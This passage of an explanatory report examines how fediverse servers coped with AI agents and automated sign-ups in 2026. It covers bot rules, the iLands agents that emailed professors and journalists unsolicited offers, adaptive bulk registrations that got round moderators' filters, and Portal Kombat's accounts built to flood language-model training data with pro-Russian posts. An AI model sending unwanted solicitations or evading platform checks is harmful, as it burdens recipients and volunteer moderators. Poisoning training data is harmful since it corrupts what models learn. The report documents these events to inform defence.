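| Fediverse server signature | No evidence | The sending server | No evidence | No evidence |
| Invitation tree or vouching | No evidence | The newcomer, and partly the member who vouched | A tree shows accounts in the same branch | A member's opinion |
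| Moltbook's claim through X | No, because people could post with an agent's key | Whoever controls the X account | Shows agents claimed by the same X account | No evidence |

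## AI agents sign up by themselves, 2026

Most of these credentials were new or unfinished in 2026. When AI agents began applying for accounts in large numbers that year, the volunteers who ran servers mostly had to manage with a sign-up form, the bot flag and a page of rules.

At least one warning had come in July 2025 from Kyle Kingsbury, the moderator who worried about shutting real people out of small communities. He strongly suspected that a market research company or its subcontractor was using a language model to look over a Mastodon server, write a plausible application for an account, and then post text linking to the company's reports (quoted in Willison, 2025). If he was right, written applications were no longer much of an obstacle, because moderators could judge applicants only by their writing.

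Some of the agents that appeared in 2026 openly identified themselves as AI agents. Thousands of others belonged to customers of a single company, and covert networks opened accounts that posed as ordinary users. The mass registrations of September 2026 are hard to place in any of these groups because it is unclear who was responsible for them.

### Agents that declare themselves

In December 2025 the Mastodon server datasci.social still allowed bots. Its *Clarifying the spam rule* (2025) required owners to ask for permission, tick the bot flag, and limit the bot to one post a day unless the moderators allowed more. A few new accounts had been posting automatically and often, and the moderators didn't want them to crowd out people's posts in the server's shared feed. They waited until December 10 to enforce the rule so that owners had time to comply.

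Less than nine months later, the server stopped admitting bots. On August 30, Szell (2026) announced a new rule, "Only human users", and explained that AI bots had increased attempted sign-ups by more than 1,000% in recent weeks. Szell added that the bots wouldn't care, but that the rule was now explicit.

A 1,000% increase means eleven times as many attempts, but Szell gave no totals, so weekly attempts may have risen from 2 to 22 or from 100 to 1,100. The announcement also didn't explain how the moderators knew AI was involved. The rule can't stop automated applications, but it lets moderators remove an account as soon as they learn it is automated, without waiting for it to post too much. Taken literally, it also excludes a student whose bot posts one train bulletin a day, even though she followed the December rule and had nothing to do with the sign-ups.

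Another server, toot.wales, tried charging AI agents. Its bot policy tells them they owe a $100 account processing fee and $10 for each email, to help cover the cost of dealing with them, according to jaz (2026), who helps run the server. On September 16, jaz published an email from an agent called Arkady, which had opened an account before reading the policy, and remarked that it still owed them $110. Arkady wrote that it could not meet the terms, which it understood to include naming a human owner who would stand behind it. It said it would post nothing and asked the moderators to delete the account.

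The charge resembles the entry fees that economists had studied, but those fees work only if nobody can join without paying. Arkady already had its account when it learned of the charge, so toot.wales was relying on the agent to read the policy and act on it. A spammer's agent would have no reason to do either. Since the fee applies only to accounts that identify themselves as agents, it also gives operators a reason not to disclose that their accounts are run by agents.

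The demand for a named owner may be more useful. It is unclear from Arkady's email whether the agent lacked the money, an owner willing to be named, or both. If nobody was willing to answer for the agent, the policy worked much as Wikipedia's does and kept out a bot whose mistakes the moderators would have had to handle. The email is also weak evidence about how agents behave, because a person could have written it or told the agent what to write. People had posed as agents on Moltbook earlier in the year.

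Mastodon.social, one of the two servers that Mastodon's own organization runs, suspended the account of an agent called Andy, which runs on Claude. The only source for what happened is Andy's own *What Happened When mastodon.social Suspended My AI Agent Account*. Andy wrote that it had set the bot flag and had told another user in a post that it kept memory files between sessions and that an operator gave it direction. The moderators cited that post among others when they suspended the account, explaining that "mastodon.social does not host generative AI accounts".

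The server's rules support the decision. Mastodon's *Community Standards* require people to disclose AI-generated content and prohibit accounts that post mainly or only such content, so labeling the posts doesn't make such an account acceptable. Andy also wrote that there was no appeal. The standards mention an appeals process, so Andy may not have used it.

Andy listed accounts on seven other servers, but only the one on toot.wales worked. Three were still unconfirmed, and Andy could not get into the remaining three, so the list does not support its claim that most of the servers were fine with its presence. toot.wales had asked no questions. Andy's post has no date, so the server may not have introduced its charges yet, or perhaps nobody there had noticed the account.

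Mastodon's rule is reasonable for a server whose members come to talk with people, and it spares moderators from judging each agent on its merits. But it gives operators a reason to hide that their accounts are run by agents. Moderators could identify Andy as an agent from its bot flag and its remarks about its operator, whereas Yan and colleagues' participants missed most of the agents that hid what they were. The December rule at datasci.social had at least given operators a reason to declare their bots, since declared bots could stay.

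Operators who want to run an agent openly can also look for a server that caters to agents. One such server, kept.live, advertised accounts for autonomous agents on the fediverse, the AT Protocol and Nostr, with no CAPTCHAs and no rules against bots. Administrators of other servers could block all of kept.live, as some blocked botsin.space, but kept.live's advertisement showed less concern for consent than botsin.space had. It invited agents to post and reply around the clock and promised them an audience of "millions of real users", most of whom had presumably never asked to hear from an agent. Administrators would probably be quicker to block a server like that, and the block would also cut off any agents there that bothered nobody.

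### iLands and the emails nobody asked for

iLands is a company whose customers create AI agents and send them out to find work. An agent can spend what it earns on tokens, the units of text that language model providers charge for, and so pay for its own running costs. In September 2026, journalists, academics and lawyers were receiving emails from these agents, which offered services that the recipients didn't want.

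Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), by Ernie Smith, describes more than a dozen such emails that arrived in three days. In one, an agent using the name Leo Ashford corrected a myth that Smith had repeated on his website's error page, then offered its research services. The usual price was around $25. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists other offers, including a fact-check for $20 and descriptions of what an agent had seen on exposed surveillance cameras. Jeff Sebo, a professor at New York University who studies AI consciousness and welfare, told Koebler that he had received about 40 emails in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and most asked for money in some way.

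These emails are harder to filter by their text than older spam, because each agent writes its own and adapts it to the recipient. But all the ones Smith received came from the domain iLands.app, so a mail server could refuse the whole domain.

The company's founder, Kaixin Tang, apologized to Sebo on X. Tang wrote that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails", but accepted that this did not make them less of a burden. iLands added an unsubscribe link, which Koebler confirmed. Tang said the company was still reviewing rate limits, controls for stopping contact, and "cross-agent deduplication", which presumably means keeping several agents from approaching the same person.

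If Tang is right, nobody decided to send Sebo 40 emails; many agents looking for paid work or conversation independently picked a professor who writes about AI minds. iLands counted 77,508 active agents on October 23, all but 152 of them created on its own platform. If one agent in a thousand sends the same professor a single email, he gets about 78. Preventing this requires a limit on how many emails each person receives from all agents combined, not just on how many each agent sends, and iLands is in the best position to impose one. Usenet's Breidbart index similarly counted posts across senders.

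The agents might keep sending emails even if hardly anyone replied. iLands reports that one of them earned $25 for a history of the Hoosac Tunnel, the first completed job of its kind in the company's program for paid outside work. Suppose an agent can find a recipient and write an email for 2 cents (an invented figure), and one email in a thousand leads to a $25 job. The agent would spend $20 to earn $25, and 999 people would receive an email that led to no job. Many agents may be doing worse, since several offered Koebler a story about how little they were earning.

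The agents identified themselves as AI, but it is harder to decide who is responsible. A customer creates each agent, while the company hosts it and sends its email. According to Tang, nobody instructed the agents to write. Anyone who wants the emails to stop can most practically complain to the company, because it controls the domain and all the agents.

The company's published figures show that 5,210 agents had posted, interacted or changed a profile on an outside social network. All of them did so on X, so the figures do not connect the company's agents with the fediverse. On September 14, a moderator of the Mastodon server Wandering Shop, who posts as Managing Barista and Janitor (2026), wrote about hearing of sign-up spam on other servers, which had led to Smith's article about iLands. The post contains no evidence that the company's agents were responsible for the sign-ups.

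### The "Boom Protocol" registrations

Those sign-ups were part of a wave that began to trouble fediverse administrators around September 10. IFTAS's *"Boom Protocol" Spam* (2026), first published on September 11, collected advice about the bulk creation of accounts linked to the name "BoomProtocolProbe". It did not identify the operator or a motive.

One administrator, Jerry of hear-me.social, rejected dozens of applications by hand before putting an automatic filter in front of the server. The filter blocked 59 attempts in about eight hours. Reading them at five minutes each would have taken almost five hours.

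Some other administrators added an automatic check to the server's database. People testing Fediponics, a service that screens sign-ups, could have it suspend accounts that contained certain keywords. These defenses all relied on something the fake applications had in common, so they worked only until the operator changed it. IFTAS reported that the attack had changed several times within days and that each countermeasure was "quickly overcome".

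IFTAS asked administrators not to publish details, because the operator might be reading their posts and adapting. It suggested using email and private groups instead. One administrator announced a fix that took about two minutes to apply, but would share it only by private message.

This probably slowed the operator down, but it also made help harder to find. In October 2024, volunteers could work quietly because they only needed to reach the servers sending the spam. In September 2026, any server with a sign-up form might be the next target. An administrator with no contacts among other administrators might never hear of the fix, and someone running a server alone is especially likely to lack those contacts.

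Requiring approval for new accounts did not fully solve the problem either. Spiegel (2026) explains in *購読スパムとかフォローだけスパムとか* that fake applications pile up in the queue and bury the genuine ones. At the rate on hear-me.social, a server would receive 177 fake applications a day. If four real people also applied, the moderators would have to find them among 181. But Wandering Shop's moderator credited manual approval with sparing that server. Both can be true, since approval keeps bots from posting, but the time it takes depends on how many apply.

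On September 21, the administrator of the Italian server mastodon.uno, posting as mastodon admin (2026), wrote that an attack by AI bots was continuing. Some of the better-equipped Mastodon servers had overcome it, but another server, poliverso.org, had gone offline several times in recent days. The post doesn't mention Boom Protocol, so this may have been a separate attack.

It is unclear how much of this was done by AI agents. IFTAS lists the registrations on its front page under "GenAI Agentic bulk account creation", and it may have evidence that it chose not to publish. Its public post shows only that software was creating the accounts. The rapid changes of approach would fit either an agent that notices a refusal and tries something else or a person who reads administrators' posts and edits a script. Jerry's experience suggests a script, at least for that day, because one fixed filter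 caught 59 attempts in a row.

### Mastodon's new sign-up method

In September, Mastodon's developers acknowledged an ongoing wave of "subscription spam throughout the fediverse", in a notice that Spiegel reproduced. They were looking for a fix, but warned that it would probably involve "deep changes in the sign-up flow" and might stop existing apps from registering new users.

The first beta of Mastodon 5.0, released on November 4, added a new sign-up method, according to Releasebot's *Mastodon Release Notes* (2026). With the older method, an app collects a newcomer's details and submits them to the server. The new method uses OAuth, the standard that apps already use to send people to their own server to log in. Newcomers can now register there too, which gives the server more control over what they see and which checks they have to pass. The older method still works, but the developers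 plan to remove it in a later version.

Moderators can also see which app somebody used to register, which is most useful for comparing accounts. Forty applicants who claim to be unconnected deserve a closer look if they all used the same app and few other people use it. Another setting lets a server delay the confirmation email until it has approved an account, so it no longer has to email every address that a bot enters.

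The beta also includes an experimental feature for synchronizing lists of blocked and allowed servers, which previously required outside tools such as FediCheck. Mastodon's developers expect to turn the feature on for everyone in the following release, which could help the many small servers whose administrators never installed such a tool.

The release notes don't mention the September wave, but the new sign-up method closely fits the developers' warning. The new method should stop scripts written for the older one once the older one is gone. It will be less effective against AI agents that can operate a web browser, since they can fill in the server's page much as a person would. Whether it stops those agents will depend on the checks the administrator puts on the page.

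Better registration also doesn't protect existing accounts. In October, spammers took over many accounts on the server TechHub, according to Fediverse Report. The moderators couldn't simply ban all these accounts, because they belonged to real members.

### Portal Kombat

Portal Kombat, a Russian state-sponsored influence operation, avoids the flood of registrations that would alert an administrator. IFTAS's *Portal Kombat Activity Shifting to AT Protocol PDS Operations* (2026), an advisory dated December 5, reports that the operation moved its account creation to the AT Protocol in November, after more than a year of activity on ActivityPub. The operation looks for personal data servers with open registration and possibly nobody monitoring them.

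An affected server gets only a handful of new accounts a day, too few to trip a rate limit. But if the operation opened five accounts a day on each of sixty servers, it would have 9,000 after a month. An administrator could lower the limit to catch five a day, but then an ordinary busy day would trip it too.

According to IFTAS, the accounts are meant to spread thousands of copies of the same post to overwhelm large language models with pro-Russian content. If so, the operation doesn't need human followers as long as its text appears where AI companies collect material.

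This makes several of the usual defenses less useful. Labels can hide the posts from Alice, but a program that collects posts straight from a relay still gets the text unless its developers choose to apply the labels. Defederation also leaves the posts public where they first appeared. The most thorough remedy is for the host server to delete the accounts, but the operation chooses the servers least likely to do so.

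IFTAS is trying to contact the people who run the affected servers. It recommends that they refuse or review sign-ups from temporary email addresses, add a CAPTCHA, and either require an invitation or close registration if nobody is watching. It keeps a public list of affected servers, which it updates by hand for now, and may extend its denylist of abandoned fediverse servers to personal data servers. Disconnecting a neglected server at the relay would also cut off any real users it has.

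The advisory provides good evidence of automation. IFTAS has a catalog of the accounts' known usernames and profile templates, and thousands of copies of one post are so easy to detect that the Breidbart index would have caught them in 1994. None of this requires a language model, and the advisory doesn't say that AI agents open or run the accounts. The operation's intended audience is language models, but that isn't evidence that it also uses them. An operation that used them could give each account its own profile and wording, which would make IFTAS's catalog much less helpful.

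### What the people running servers want

Slow registration is easier to detect with information from many servers. The administrator of one server sees five odd accounts a day, which may mean nothing. Somebody who could see all 60 servers would see 300 a day and soon notice what they had in common.

Fediponics, the screening service that some administrators used in September, offers something like this. Downes (2026), in *Fediponics*, quotes the vendor's promise to score each new sign-up, catch bots before they post, and share "threat signals across instances". Downes doesn't run a server and hadn't tried the service. The vendor also says it publishes the scoring program, so anyone can read the code and run it free on a single server. When Downes looked, the program's page on the code-sharing site GitHub seemed to be gone, which he called "not a good sign". Administrators have reason to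 care, since such a service may handle information about everyone who applies, most of whom are presumably people.

Many administrators want this kind of help anyway. On October 15, IFTAS published its 2026 survey of people who run and moderate servers. According to Fediverse Report's summary, respondents named automated spam campaigns and generative AI agents as the main challenges for moderators. Spam detection was still the tool operators wanted most, while disinformation detection had risen from seventh place to second.

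The survey in IFTAS's *The 2026 Social Web Operations Survey is Open* (2026) covers communities including services on ActivityPub, the AT Protocol and Nostr, and volunteer-run groups on Reddit and Discord. Comparisons with the previous year need care because the two samples differ.

| | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 184 | More than 400 |
| Share of known fediverse accounts | About 42% | About a third |
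| Strain on respondents | One in five moderators reported trauma or burnout | 14% had burnout at the time or in the past year, and another 27% felt close to it |

More than twice as many servers took part in 2026, but together they had a smaller share of the network's accounts, so the average server in the sample was probably much smaller. Small servers can have different problems. The burnout questions also seem to have differed, so the figures don't show whether burnout became more or less common. Answering was voluntary, and people with the most trouble may have been especially keen to respond, or too tired to.

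Even with these reservations, the 2026 figures suggest that the network has little spare capacity. About 41% of respondents had burned out or felt close to it from their community work. On servers with more than ten accounts, 58% of moderation teams consisted entirely of volunteers. In IFTAS's 2025 survey, 45% of administrators were handling three or more major jobs at once, such as maintaining the server, writing its rules and dealing with reports. In October 2026 many of them also had to fix an urgent security flaw, and some servers, including Bonn.social, shut down temporarily because of it.

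When asked in the survey what might relieve them, operators wrote that it was crucial to be able to step away and trust somebody else to take over. Two thirds (67%) wanted tools to give people they trusted on other servers some of a moderator's powers, and 60% wanted to be able to delegate defense against bots and spam to shared services.

These two requests involve different kinds of trust. If Alice lets a moderator from elm.example cover oak.example overnight, she knows who made each decision and can ask about it in the morning. A shared service can compare sign-ups across hundreds of servers, which a borrowed moderator can't do. But if it wrongly rejects a shy newcomer, several servers may turn that person away on the same day, and Alice may not be able to find out why. She could reduce the risk by letting the service sort the queue and having a person make the final decision, though that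 would save her less time.

A shared service for screening sign-ups also costs money. Of the servers that reported their finances, 65% ran at a loss every month. Together they spent about €85,000 a month and took in €37,000, so they were €48,000 short before paying for outside screening.
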